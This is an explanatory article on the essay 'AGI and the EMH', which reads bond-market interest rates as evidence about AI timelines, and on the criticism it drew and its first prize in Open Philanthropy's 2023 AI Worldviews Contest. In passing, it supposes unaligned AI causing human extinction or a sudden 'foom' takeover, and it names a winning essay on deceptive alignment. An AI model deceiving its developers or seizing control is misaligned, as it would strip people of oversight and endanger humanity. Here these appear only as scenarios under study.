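# "AGI and the EMH" and Its First Prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest

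## The essay's argument, January 2023

*AGI and the EMH* is an essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish about what interest rates imply for the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. They posted it on 10 January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and much of the concern about AI risk and the money to reduce it comes from the movement. That September, Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the essay one of two first-prize winners. The foundation Open Philanthropy had run the contest to find challenges to its views on AI.

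The essay is about AI timelines, which are estimates of when very advanced AI will arrive. "AGI" in the title stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. The argument is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most work on timelines starts from the technology, looking at computing power and the pace of research, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish started from the bond market. They reasoned that if investors believed in short timelines, meaning that transformative AI would come soon, long-term interest rates would be high. At the time of writing, those rates were low.

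### Why AI would raise interest rates

The argument depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. A bond that pays 5% while prices rise by 3% leaves its owner about 2% better off. Ordinary government bonds pay fixed sums of money, so nobody knows their real return in advance. The payments on an inflation-linked bond rise with prices, so its yield directly approximates a real interest rate. The approximation is imperfect because the yield also includes compensation for risk and for the difficulty of selling a less traded bond. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this but use the raw yields.

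To connect these yields with AI they use the Ramsey rule, a standard equation of macroeconomics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, and g is the growth rate people expect over the same period. The term ρ is time discounting, or how much less people value the future than the present, including because they might not live to see it. The term σ measures consumption smoothing, people's preference for steady spending over time. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar helps them more now, while they are poorer. As they save less and borrow more, the interest rate has to rise until lending is worthwhile again.

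The authors set ρ at 0.01 and σ at 1. With growth of 2% a year, the rule gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. For the growth that AI might bring, they used Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), which examines whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year, doubling every two to three years. Growth since 1900 has averaged about 3%. With 30% growth, the rule gives a real rate of 31%. In the authors' data on inflation-linked bonds, the real rate had never passed 5%.

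The risk of extinction enters the argument through ρ, the rate of time preference. "AGI and the EMH" gives the example of a person who sees a 50% chance that humanity dies out within the year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If this person borrows $10 at a zero real interest rate, the expected repayment is $5, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%. At that rate, the person owes $20 if humanity survives, so the expected repayment equals the $10 borrowed.

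In the essay, aligned AI brings very fast growth and unaligned AI brings human extinction. Either prospect discourages saving, which raises real interest rates. An observer can therefore use the bond market to judge whether investors expect one of these outcomes, without knowing which one they expect.

Share prices lack this property, and in an appendix Chow and colleagues argue against using them to forecast timelines. A chipmaker's high share price can reflect hopes for aligned AI but never fear of extinction, which would make all shares worthless. The firm that builds transformative AI might be privately held or cap its profits, or a government might seize them. Even good news has an uncertain effect, because a share's price is roughly its future profits divided by a discount rate. If AI raised the discount rate by more than it raised profits, the price would fall.

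The authors also consider inequality. The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person, but the gains from AI might go to a small elite, leaving everyone else with the usual reasons to save. The authors reply that wealthier investors have more influence on asset prices, so the elite's wish to spend early would dominate, and that growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefits across the economy. The first reply holds only if the future winners already have enough money or credit to move the bond market, which the authors do not show.

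### The rates of 2022 and the model

The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It had averaged 0.7% over the year, and in March it was still below zero. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, which meant that buyers who held it to maturity were certain to lose purchasing power.

The jump from 3% to 31% assumes certainty about AI, which nobody had in 2022. The essay therefore uses a small model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. The annual chance is 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, a smoothed version of the timelines that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published in 2022. The economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that the AI is unaligned and humanity dies out, and an 85% chance that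 the economy grows by 30% a year from then on.

The model gives a real interest rate of 2.8% if there is no prospect of transformative AI. With Cotra's timelines, the 30-year real rate is 5.9%.

The rate is 5.9%, far below 31%, because a bond is valuable mainly in futures where transformative AI has not arrived before the bond pays out. If unaligned AI arrives before a thirty-year bond pays out, nobody collects. If aligned AI arrives twenty years before the payout, the owner is about 190 times richer by then and hardly notices the payment. The futures without transformative AI, with their ordinary growth, therefore largely set the bond's price. Each year's chance of arrival works much like a chance that the payment becomes worthless, so lenders want extra interest of about that size. Cotra's yearly chances average 3.3% over the thirty years, close to the 3.1 percentage points that the model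 adds.

The same reasoning explains a result that looks odd at first. Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. To the owner of a distant bond payment, great riches and death come to nearly the same thing. The date of arrival matters far more:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
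| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's timelines) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The first three benchmarks and the 15% chance of misalignment came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had announced prizes in 2022 for work that changed its views on AI. Chow and colleagues call the 15% and the 20% the fund's median estimates, but a footnote to the announcement describes them as the subjective probabilities of one team member, Nick Beckstead. The 10% and the 45% were the points to which an entrant had to move the fund's 20% to win $500,000, rather than forecasts. Beckstead's 15% also covered disasters in which humanity survives with its prospects drastically reduced, while the model treats all of these as extinction. This difference matters little within the model, because its result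 depends only weakly on the figure.

"AGI and the EMH" also considers the risk of economic stagnation. People who fear stagnation save more, which lowers interest rates and might mask an effect of AI. The authors assumed a 20% chance that the economy would fall into permanent zero growth by 2053, which they thought was higher than realistic. Even with that assumption, Cotra's timelines raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points.

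### The historical evidence

The argument so far is theoretical, and research on real interest rates has a poor reputation. The economist Tyler Cowen has proposed, as a law, that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". Chow and colleagues partly agree, and blame much of the confusion on measurement, because most earlier studies subtracted a guess at expected inflation from ordinary interest rates, often using old bonds on which the government might well have defaulted. Yields on inflation-linked bonds avoid the guess, but the record is short, beginning in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States.

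"AGI and the EMH" plots each real yield against the country's average growth over the next ten years and finds that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. The pattern also held over 15 and 20 years in Britain and the United States, the two countries with long enough data. A line fitted through the points implies that the American 10-year rate of 1.6% would be followed by a decade of 2.6% annual growth, and the British rate of −0.2% by 0.7%. Neither forecast is consistent with an economy transformed by AI, though the authors warn that this takes the fitted line "far too seriously".

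They ran no formal statistical tests, and their caveats are substantial. The periods overlap, growth in the four countries moves together, and both rates and growth change slowly, so the chart's many dots represent few independent observations. The British series up to 2022 contains only three separate ten-year periods and one complete twenty-year period. The correlation also cannot show that expected growth caused the high rates, because ageing populations and longer retirements were affecting saving over the same decades. No country in the sample came close to 30% growth. The authors reply that growth on that scale would outweigh every other influence on rates, which is plausible but comes from their theory rather than the data. They also compared interest rates with growth, neither adjusted for inflation, for 39 countries since 1954, and found a positive relationship that they rated as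 much weaker evidence.

There is no comparable record for extinction risk, because no one can measure how it has changed over time. The nearest substitute is fear of nuclear war. A few Cold War studies found that people who thought war likely saved less, but "AGI and the EMH" criticizes these studies in its own notes, remarking that three outliers seem to drive the result of one that compared 19 rich countries. A more serious problem is that economists generally think a disaster people expect to survive *lowers* real rates, because they save to prepare for it. The essay's argument requires the risk to raise real rates, and only a disaster that leaves no one to spend the savings clearly does that.

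Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore put most weight on how individuals behave when their own life expectancy changes. Their best evidence comes from *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, in which Baranov and Kohler used differences in when and where AIDS drugs became available in Malawi. Savings and spending on education rose where people could get treatment and so expect to live longer. This fits the essay's claim that people save less when they expect to die sooner. But Baranov and Kohler also note that, in theory, a longer life could raise or lower saving, so their result is an empirical finding about Malawi that theory did not guarantee.

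A second study from Malawi supports the essay less well than Chow and colleagues supposed. Researchers showed adults aged 45 and over videos and statistics explaining that people in the country now live longer. Chow and colleagues cite an early version as evidence that higher life expectancy led people to invest more in farming and livestock. The published version, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024), reports that participants became more optimistic about the survival of others but did not change their expectations about their own. The change in their behaviour was therefore probably not caused by an expectation of living longer themselves.

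The remaining example is Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to around 60 years. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, a large effect, though on schooling rather than saving.

"AGI and the EMH" concedes that lower saving by individuals does not necessarily raise interest rates for a whole economy. The extinction half of the argument therefore rests mainly on theory. If fear of extinction did not move rates, low rates would be evidence only against expectations of an AI boom and would not show whether investors expected extinction.

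### How much low rates can rule out

To get from "investors do not expect transformative AI soon" to "it is not coming soon", the essay relies on the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), which holds that prices already reflect public information, so no one can expect to beat the market systematically. The authors consider this a reasonable starting point because anyone who knew better could profit by trading until the price was right. In one of their examples, shares in lithium producers rose by 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, while those of firms producing other candidate metals stayed flat, although the government had not revealed that the bomb used lithium. In such cases traders uncovered a fact that some people already knew, which is a different task from forecasting a technology thirty years ahead. The authors list tests of markets' long-range foresight among the work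 still to do.

"AGI and the EMH" also mentions a problem that the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. Nobody can test whether a price is right without a theory of what the right price would be, so every test of market efficiency is also a test of that theory. A low real interest rate could therefore mean that investors do not expect transformative AI, that they are badly informed, or that the Ramsey rule poorly predicts how their expectations affect rates.

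During 2022 the American 30-year real rate climbed from −0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute the rise to high inflation, Russia's war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, not to news about AI. That is surely right, but it shows that ordinary events can move the rate by two points in a year. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add half a point, which no one could pick out from such movements. The model's own error is also larger than half a point. Without any AI, it predicts a rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the 1.6% that investors actually received. Chow and colleagues answer that the model's level is unreliable and that one should look at the *difference* AI makes. But we observe only a level in the market, so to find the difference we have to know what the rate would have been without AI. A 20% chance by 2043 would add 1.1 points, which would also fit within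 that uncertainty.

If investors had instead put the chance of transformative AI by 2032 at 50%, the model would add 6.5 percentage points to real interest rates, more than the highest real rate anywhere in the authors' data. No plausible mixture of war, ageing and central bank policy could hide an effect that large. Cotra's timelines would add three points, and the evidence counts against them but is not decisive. So the argument is much stronger against the view that transformative AI is probably less than ten years away than against a modest probability of it over two or three decades. The essay's subtitle, which states that markets expect neither kind of AI for thirty years, does not make this distinction. The authors are more careful in the conclusion, where they write that the market seems to reject timelines under ten years strongly and "does not seem to be placing particularly high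 odds" on AI arriving in the next 30 to 50 years.

"AGI and the EMH" concludes that either market prices are right and timelines are long, or prices are wrong and real interest rates are due to rise. In the second case, it argues, people who are confident of short timelines should bet against government bonds or borrow while rates are low. The paper leans towards the first possibility, because a three-point error in long-term rates would mean at least $1 trillion of mispricing in US government bonds alone, which professional investors seem unlikely to overlook. It presents its argument as the best available evidence on timelines from an outside view, meaning one based on general evidence such as market prices rather than a detailed model of how AI will develop. It also describes the argument as "only one model among a mixture of models" that a forecaster should consider.

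## First readers and their objections, January to July 2023

Chow and colleagues published the essay on the EA Forum, in Chow's Substack newsletter, and on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk is a main subject. The same month, Tyler Cowen excerpted it on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023), under the heading "Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?", and called the three authors "all favorite thinkers of mine". The EA Forum version drew more than 170 comments. The person who featured it there warned that it seemed wrong, or at least open to serious dispute.

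Cowen's readers could follow the argument without knowing anything about AI, because it uses only market prices and textbook growth theory. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also challenged people with dramatic beliefs to bet on them. They suggested several joking slogans for the essay, including "You can short the apocalypse", with a nod to Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog with Cowen.

"AGI and the EMH" admitted to "badly violating" Cowen's "Third Law", which states that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. It called the law "Gödelian", after the logician Kurt Gödel, presumably because the law is itself a proposition about real interest rates and so would be wrong by its own terms. Cowen's interest in the essay did not mean he agreed with it. Marginal Revolution soon linked to a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who rejected the essay's main conclusion.

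### Bet or borrow

The essay's first advice to believers in short timelines was to bet that real rates would rise. The simplest way is to "short" government bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, because new bonds then pay more than old ones. The essay mentions that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about his short position in 30-year bonds.

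Chow and colleagues estimated how much bondholders would lose if interest rates rose by three percentage points. They used duration, a measure in years of how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. When rates rise by one percentage point, the price falls by roughly the duration in per cent. Privately held US government bonds were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years, so a three-point rise would cut their value by about 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for 55% of the sensitivity. Chow and colleagues assumed that only the rates on these bonds would rise, and rounded the loss down to $1 trillion. Traders could not collect all of that as profit, because selling on that scale would push prices down.

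The essay suggested that an individual could short a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years, which by the same rule would lose 60% of its value. The authors recognized that the rule overstates large moves. For a bond with a single payment 20 years away, the loss would be closer to 45%. They also named a fund that uses triple leverage to bet against ordinary long-term bonds, and estimated a "mouth-watering" gain of 162%.

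Several commenters objected that if rates took ten years to rise, a 162% gain would come to about 10% a year, roughly what shares had returned, and that the trade would lose heavily if rates did not rise. The fund also resets its leverage every day, so its return depends on the path rates take as well as their final level. Mowshowitz thought that believers in transformative AI would do better to buy shares in companies likely to profit from it. Another commenter pointed out that if rates jumped within a year, the whole gain would arrive within a year. The value of the trade therefore depends on when other investors change their minds, which cannot be learned from an estimate of AI timelines.

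The second piece of advice was to borrow at rates that were too low and spend the money now, for example on AI safety, work to prevent AI from causing serious harm. The authors called this "impatient philanthropy", the reverse of the "patient philanthropy" proposed by the economist Philip Trammell, who argued that donors who care equally about all future years should invest their money and give it much later. Someone who expects extinction or vast wealth soon has reason to give early, whether or not bond prices ever correct.

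Commenters noted that nobody gives individuals large unsecured loans due in 15 years or more, and that a mortgage is the nearest thing most people can get. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, was asked whether effective altruists should borrow for AI safety. He said not yet, and that he first wanted timelines to be "even blatantly shorter", long-term loans to be available, and something useful to spend the money on.

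### Had traders considered AI?

The top comment on the essay by Chow and colleagues argued that bond prices contained no forecast of transformative AI. "Market prices aren't mystical, they're aggregations of traders' cognition", the commenter wrote. The commenter reasoned that share prices predict how companies will do because many people study those companies and the people who judge well get more money to trade with, but that nobody at trading firms seemed to be studying AI timelines and interest rates in this way.

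Mowshowitz thought this was slightly too strong, because a few investors, himself included, had taken AI into account. But he agreed that their effect on interest rates was tiny. He expected markets to react late and too little even as AI became more important, and wrote that he would be very surprised if prices fully reflected its impact by the end of 2024.

A reader who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund told Chow and colleagues that nobody in those markets talked about AI causing a massive increase in growth. The trader added that traders rarely priced in even known events more than a year or two ahead, such as the Y2K computer bug or a contentious election in Italy. One anonymous trader's account is limited evidence, but it fits the commenters' suspicion.

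The authors replied that the objection would apply to anyone who expects to beat the market, since all such people think they have noticed something that others have missed. Critics therefore needed to explain why AI was different. The authors also denied that investors were unaware of AGI. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected it within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to between 30% and 50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. These examples show that prominent investors had heard of the idea, but Wood and Son invested in technology companies, so the examples do not show that anyone was using it to price government bonds.

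Both sides appealed to the early months of Covid-19. Some commenters recalled preparing for a pandemic in late January and early February 2020, while American shares did not begin to crash until about 20 February. Others defended the market, and one noted that 21 February was the first day when at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading internationally. At worst the market was a few weeks late, which would matter little in a thirty-year forecast of AI. But the episode makes it harder to assume that markets quickly price in any serious, publicly known risk.

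If bond traders had never considered transformative AI, low rates are no evidence that it is far off. That removes the main reason "AGI and the EMH" gives for favoring long timelines. The objection is still consistent with the paper's claim that either transformative AI is far off or market prices are wrong.

### Collecting on the end of the world

Yudkowsky objected to the bet itself. He agreed that if an infallible predictor told you everyone would die in 2030, you should stop saving for retirement, but he said it did not follow that you could make money by betting on higher interest rates.

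In Yudkowsky's account, market prices reflect future events because traders expect to be paid once everyone agrees on what happened. A trader who foresees a pandemic can profit when it arrives and nobody disputes it. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay the trader, who could profit only if most people accepted, some years in advance, that they were about to die, which Yudkowsky thought extremely unlikely. He summed up the trader's choice as "If you're right, you're dead and not paid", while a trader who is wrong is embarrassed and loses the job. Low interest rates may therefore mean only that traders do not expect most people to believe in imminent doom within the next few years.

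In April 2023, the forum user Jakob (2023) extended the argument to good outcomes in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*. Jakob imagined a machine that will pay out $100 once. If the payment is certain and the owner is also compensated for waiting, a patient investor would pay $99 for the machine today. But if it pays one day after transformative AI arrives, the owner will by then be either dead or so rich that $100 means nothing, so the machine is worthless to its last owner. Nobody should buy it from the previous owner either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale back to the present, so an investor could profit only by selling it to someone more foolish.

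On this view, well-informed investors who expect transformative AI would spend more on themselves instead of trading bonds, and their spending would be far too small to move interest rates. Jakob put the world's total assets at $500 trillion or more and estimated that something like tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved. Rates would then resemble a poll of the American and European upper middle class, with no extra weight for the best informed.

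Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in the essay, conceding that the bet would fail if unaligned AI destroyed humanity overnight, a scenario that AI researchers call "foom". But they argued that anyone refusing to bet for this reason must both expect such a sudden takeover and be very sceptical of market efficiency. Replying to comments, they added that every trade depends on the price eventually becoming correct, so the objection would rule out all betting against mispriced assets. This does not answer Yudkowsky, because extinction, unlike the events that settle other trades, would leave no winners alive to be paid.

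A better answer is that AI may not arrive so suddenly. One commenter expected AI to visibly accelerate growth and cause wars or terrorism before any final catastrophe. Rates could rise during those years, and traders could spend their winnings. Under Jakob's post, Caleb Maresca used the same backward reasoning to reach the opposite result. If consumers will save less the day before transformative AI, investors should bet on higher rates two days before, others should bet three days before, and so on until today's price reflects the expectation. This argument requires money to keep some value after transformative AI, and Maresca suggested that even trillionaires might want to be richer than their neighbours. Jakob replied that if money stays valuable, people also have less reason to stop saving, which weakens the essay's claim that rates would rise.

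Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected that he knew many investors who were betting on transformative AI arriving soon, but that they did so by buying AI shares because the returns were better. These investors gave weight to futures in which property rights survive. Jakob accepted this and amended the post to say that its assumptions, borrowed from the essay, were unrealistic.

The objection is therefore strong against the essay's simplified world, in which everyone is soon either dead or rich, and weaker against a gradual transition. Where it holds, it undermines the essay's dichotomy, because timelines could be short and interest rates too low, yet investors who knew this would have no profitable way to correct the rates.

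### Too little money behind the forecast

Even investors who could profit might lack the money to move the market. One commenter argued that people controlling $1 trillion could not raise prices to the level that imminent AGI would justify if everyone else thought them mistaken. As they bought AI shares and drove up the price, sceptical owners would sell to them. Believers would likewise sell government bonds, and pension funds and banks, some of which are required by regulation to hold bonds, would buy them at a slightly lower price.

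Halperin replied that markets are not democracies. He argued that the best-informed traders have the most to gain, and that a price can change without much trading if other investors recognize new information and revise their estimates. The commenter answered that this works only if nobody wants to trade against the new price, and that plenty of traders who did not believe in AGI would, for example by selling shares that had become expensive relative to profits.

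The commenter has the stronger argument. The paper's mechanism works only if believers persuade other investors or grow rich enough to outbid them, and both can take years. Yudkowsky pointed to the financial crisis of 2008, which a few traders foresaw and profited from without moving the broader market. Shulman made a similar point about AI in a comment on Jakob's post. Investors such as Wood managed tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, but they were too few to set prices even in the semiconductor industry, and the bond market is far larger. Under this objection, as under the claim that traders had never considered AI, rates are still too low. The objection mainly weakens the case for being confident that someone would already have corrected them.

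### Would AI raise interest rates?

Other readers doubted that interest rates would rise even if every investor expected transformative AI. If they were right, the essay's either-or argument would fail completely, because both alternatives assume that such expectations would raise rates.

Their doubts start from the fact that interest rates depend on both saving and borrowing. The essay concentrates on saving, which falls when people expect to become rich or die soon. A reader of Mowshowitz's post described how borrowing might also fall. Suppose a firm plans to borrow money for a factory, then learns that in five years AI will make the same product far more cheaply. The firm cancels the factory and doesn't borrow. If enough firms do this, interest rates fall. This reasoning holds for investments that AI would make obsolete, but firms would also borrow to build their replacements, and the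 commenter did not estimate which effect is larger.

The hedge fund trader who had written to Chow and colleagues also doubted that rapid growth would require much borrowing. Humanoid robots would require large investments and so raise rates, but software that costs almost nothing to copy might produce rapid growth without them. The trader added that most of the gains would probably go to rich people, who save much of any extra income. The essay's answer was that wealthy people's wish to spend early would dominate asset prices. This assumes that they smooth consumption as the Ramsey rule describes, but the trader expected them not to. Ordinary workers might save more too, since, as Jakob noted, they could fear losing their jobs without sharing in the new wealth.

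Finally, the trader argued that if investors pushed up long-term rates ten years before an AI boom, borrowing would collapse and the economy would suffer. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would then cut short-term rates and, if necessary, buy bonds, and anyone betting on higher rates would lose money. This is a serious danger for a trader with a short horizon, but the argument is less convincing over decades. If people were spending more because they expected to be rich, holding rates down would feed inflation, which the Federal Reserve also has to control.

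Another commenter accepted the essay's theory but suggested ways low rates could coexist with expectations of explosive growth. AI might create new goods so attractive that even very rich people would want more money, or investors might see some chance of explosive growth and some chance of a very poor future. Halperin agreed that low rates were consistent with a mixture of transformative AI and a second dark age, though he thought the dark age unlikely.

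A collapse would not need to be very likely to cancel the effect on interest rates. In the essay's model, people value a bond's payment most in futures where they are poor. Suppose investors see a 45% chance that within thirty years humanity will either go extinct or become so rich that the payment hardly matters. An 8% chance of a collapse that cuts consumption to a quarter of today's level would cancel the whole effect, provided the government still paid its debts. "AGI and the EMH" had tested its result against zero growth, which is much milder than a collapse.

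Readers also challenged the historical evidence. One cited eight centuries of data from the Bank of England and thought the relation between real rates and growth looked strongly negative. Chow and colleagues replied with their usual criticism of older interest rate data. An apparent jump in the safe interest rate during the Napoleonic wars, for example, looked more like fear of default. Jakob accepted that high rates had preceded growth in the authors' data but suggested that good investment opportunities may have led firms to borrow more, which raised rates, and that the investments then produced the growth. If so, past rates could have predicted growth well without showing that people save less when they expect to be rich.

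Yudkowsky went further, arguing that economists cannot reliably predict how real interest rates respond to strange events, however careful their reasoning. He suggested that readers decide what they would have expected real rates to do in a pandemic, choose a trade in the essay's recommended bond fund, and then check what the fund's price did after Covid-19 arrived. He knew of nobody who had predicted the whole sequence of a market crash, a rapid recovery after the Federal Reserve intervened, and high inflation later. Traders who profited had made simpler bets, for example that prices would become more volatile.

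This objection comes close to Cowen's Third Law. "AGI and the EMH" had answered that law with a better measure of past real rates. But no bond has traded while investors expected 30% growth or human extinction, so better measurement cannot show how rates would respond to either expectation.

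## The contest and the first prize, March to September 2023

The Future Fund, whose figures the authors used as benchmarks, announced its competition on 23 September 2022, but the competition ended when FTX went bankrupt that November. On 21 November, Jason Schukraft, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, promised a new contest with the same purpose, less prize money and different judges (Schukraft 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Basil Halperin, seven weeks before the essay appeared, was among the readers who asked whether they should hold back finished work until the formal launch. Schukraft confirmed on 8 December that anything first posted after 23 September would count. The essay therefore qualified, although it appeared two months before the contest opened.

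### Why a funder paid for criticism

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made grants to reduce the risks of advanced AI. How much it should spend, and how quickly, depended on how soon AGI would arrive and how likely it was to lead to catastrophe. Schukraft wrote that the foundation wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI. He also did not want to waste the work many people had already put into entries for the Future Fund.

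Some readers doubted that contests were a good way to get criticism. Zach Stein-Perlman, a regular commenter on AI forecasting, thought that prizes led to little good work that people wouldn't have done anyway. An entrant in the earlier competition, who posts as porby, replied that the entry would almost certainly not exist without the prize, and that the time spent on it would otherwise have gone to work unrelated to AI. But porby had also noticed that another contest gave entrants a reason to keep their ideas secret, so that their submissions would look more original.

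### The rules

Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 in prizes and set a deadline of 31 May. Each essay had to address one of two questions:

- How likely is it that someone will develop AGI by 1 January 2043?
- If someone develops AGI by 2070, how likely is humanity to suffer an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

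An existential catastrophe here means extinction or something comparably final, such as the permanent collapse of civilization. Entrants could also write about related ideas such as transformative AI, the subject of "AGI and the EMH".

Unlike the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy set no fixed thresholds. An essay could succeed by changing a judge's central estimate or how a judge spread probability over different dates. It could also succeed by showing what further research would be worth doing, even if it changed no estimates.

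Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, one or two judges first read each essay without knowing who wrote it, to check that it was a serious attempt at the question. Up to four judges then picked at least 24 finalists, and up to eight picked the six winners. In these later rounds, judges gave each essay two scores from 0 to 10. The score for changing a judge's beliefs about AGI by 2043 or about the threat from AGI counted for 67% of the total, and the score for clarifying the concepts on which such beliefs should rest counted for 33%.

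An essay that changed no judge's beliefs could therefore score at most 3.3 out of 10, even with full marks for clarity. But an essay that scored 5 for changing beliefs and 10 for clarity would total 6.65, beating one that scored 9 and 1, for a total of 6.36. The prizes went to the highest totals, with no minimum score. A first prize therefore suggests that an essay had some effect on the judges' beliefs, but not necessarily a large one.

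### The panel

All the judges worked for Open Philanthropy, as employees or contractors. The foundation kept their names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to a particular judge's known opinions. Schukraft and Favaloro disclosed that the panel included people from both the Longtermism team and the Global Health and Wellbeing team, and that the foundation's published research on AI broadly represented the panel's views.

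"AGI and the EMH" suited such a panel. Chow and colleagues had taken their timelines from Cotra and their 30% growth rate from Davidson, two of the researchers whose work Schukraft and Favaloro listed as representative. A judge who disliked the conclusion could hardly object to those inputs and would have to dispute the economics or the accuracy of market prices.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to having only internal judges. He thought that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists in general, held strong and unusual views about AI. He wrote that social scientists increasingly agree that like-minded groups are prone to groupthink and extreme opinions, and that they would expect such a contest mainly to confirm the foundation's existing views. A foundation running a scientific prize, he wrote, would ordinarily put at most one or two of its own people on the panel, fill the other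 seats with established researchers and practitioners, and allow at least six months for original work. Open Philanthropy had given notice in November but accepted entries for less than twelve weeks. It also warned that judges would find essays of more than 5,000 words harder to engage with.

Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink. He admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview because they were less familiar with that person's style of argument. He said the foundation had considered outside judges, but it wanted the entries to change its own thinking, and outsiders would find it harder to represent its point of view. He also mentioned a separate project in which staff were working directly with people who disagreed with them about AI risk.

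The forum user Larks defended this choice with the example of a panel that included a social conservative. An essay might win by persuading that judge with arguments that nobody at Open Philanthropy accepted, which would be of no use to the foundation. Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy found compelling might not be the arguments that actually were compelling. Schukraft's reply is sufficient if the aim is only to inform one funder. But the first prize reflects what at most eight people connected with one organization found useful, so it is little evidence that economists, for example, would accept the essay's argument.

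### The winners

The contest drew 135 entries. A Good Ventures grant record, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), dates the awards to August, and Schukraft announced them at the end of September. There were two first prizes of $50,000 each. The AI researcher Quintin Pope won one, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish jointly won the other. The rules divided a team's prize evenly, so each of the three was due about $16,667.

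Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, criticized an analogy between human evolution and AI. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Human history seems to offer a precedent, since brains evolved slowly and civilization then advanced rapidly. Pope attributes that leap to culture. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn dies with them, and only genetic changes accumulate. Once people could teach the next generation, their learning accumulated too. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if people passed on only one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers do not discard learning on anything like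 that scale, so they could not produce a comparable leap by preserving more of it. Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, for instance if AI systems contribute to AI research, but he expects safety methods mostly to keep working. One commenter asked why humanity had made a second leap with the invention of farming, long after culture began.

Second prizes of $37,500 went to Zach Freitas-Groff for *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and to David Wheaton for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, about AI that pretends during training to share its developers' goals. Third prizes of $25,000 went to Michael Cohen for *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and to Alex Bates for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Ted Sanders, an unsuccessful entrant, counted five of the six winning essays as about risk. "AGI and the EMH" was the only one about when AGI would arrive. Sanders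 had expected three winners on each question, but he reread the rules and found no such guarantee.

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and experienced forecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The foundation had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research.

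### What is known of the judges' views

Nobody at Open Philanthropy appears to have publicly explained why "AGI and the EMH" won. Schukraft announced the winners without giving reasons for any individual choice. He wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning essays, and that they often found some of an essay's arguments much more convincing than others. He said they sometimes liked a crisp argument for a conclusion they rejected, because it made the disagreement easier to discuss, but he did not name the essays. He added that he could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners.

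When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that its staff did not share a single view, and that even for the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the foundation's staff, since it had asked for challenges. He was speaking of all the winning entries together, so the essay on interest rates could still have moved one judge considerably. Another reader then asked whether any submission had changed a panelist's mind in the ways the launch post described. Schukraft did not answer in that discussion, and Open Philanthropy's staff do not appear to have commented publicly since then on interest rates as evidence about timelines.

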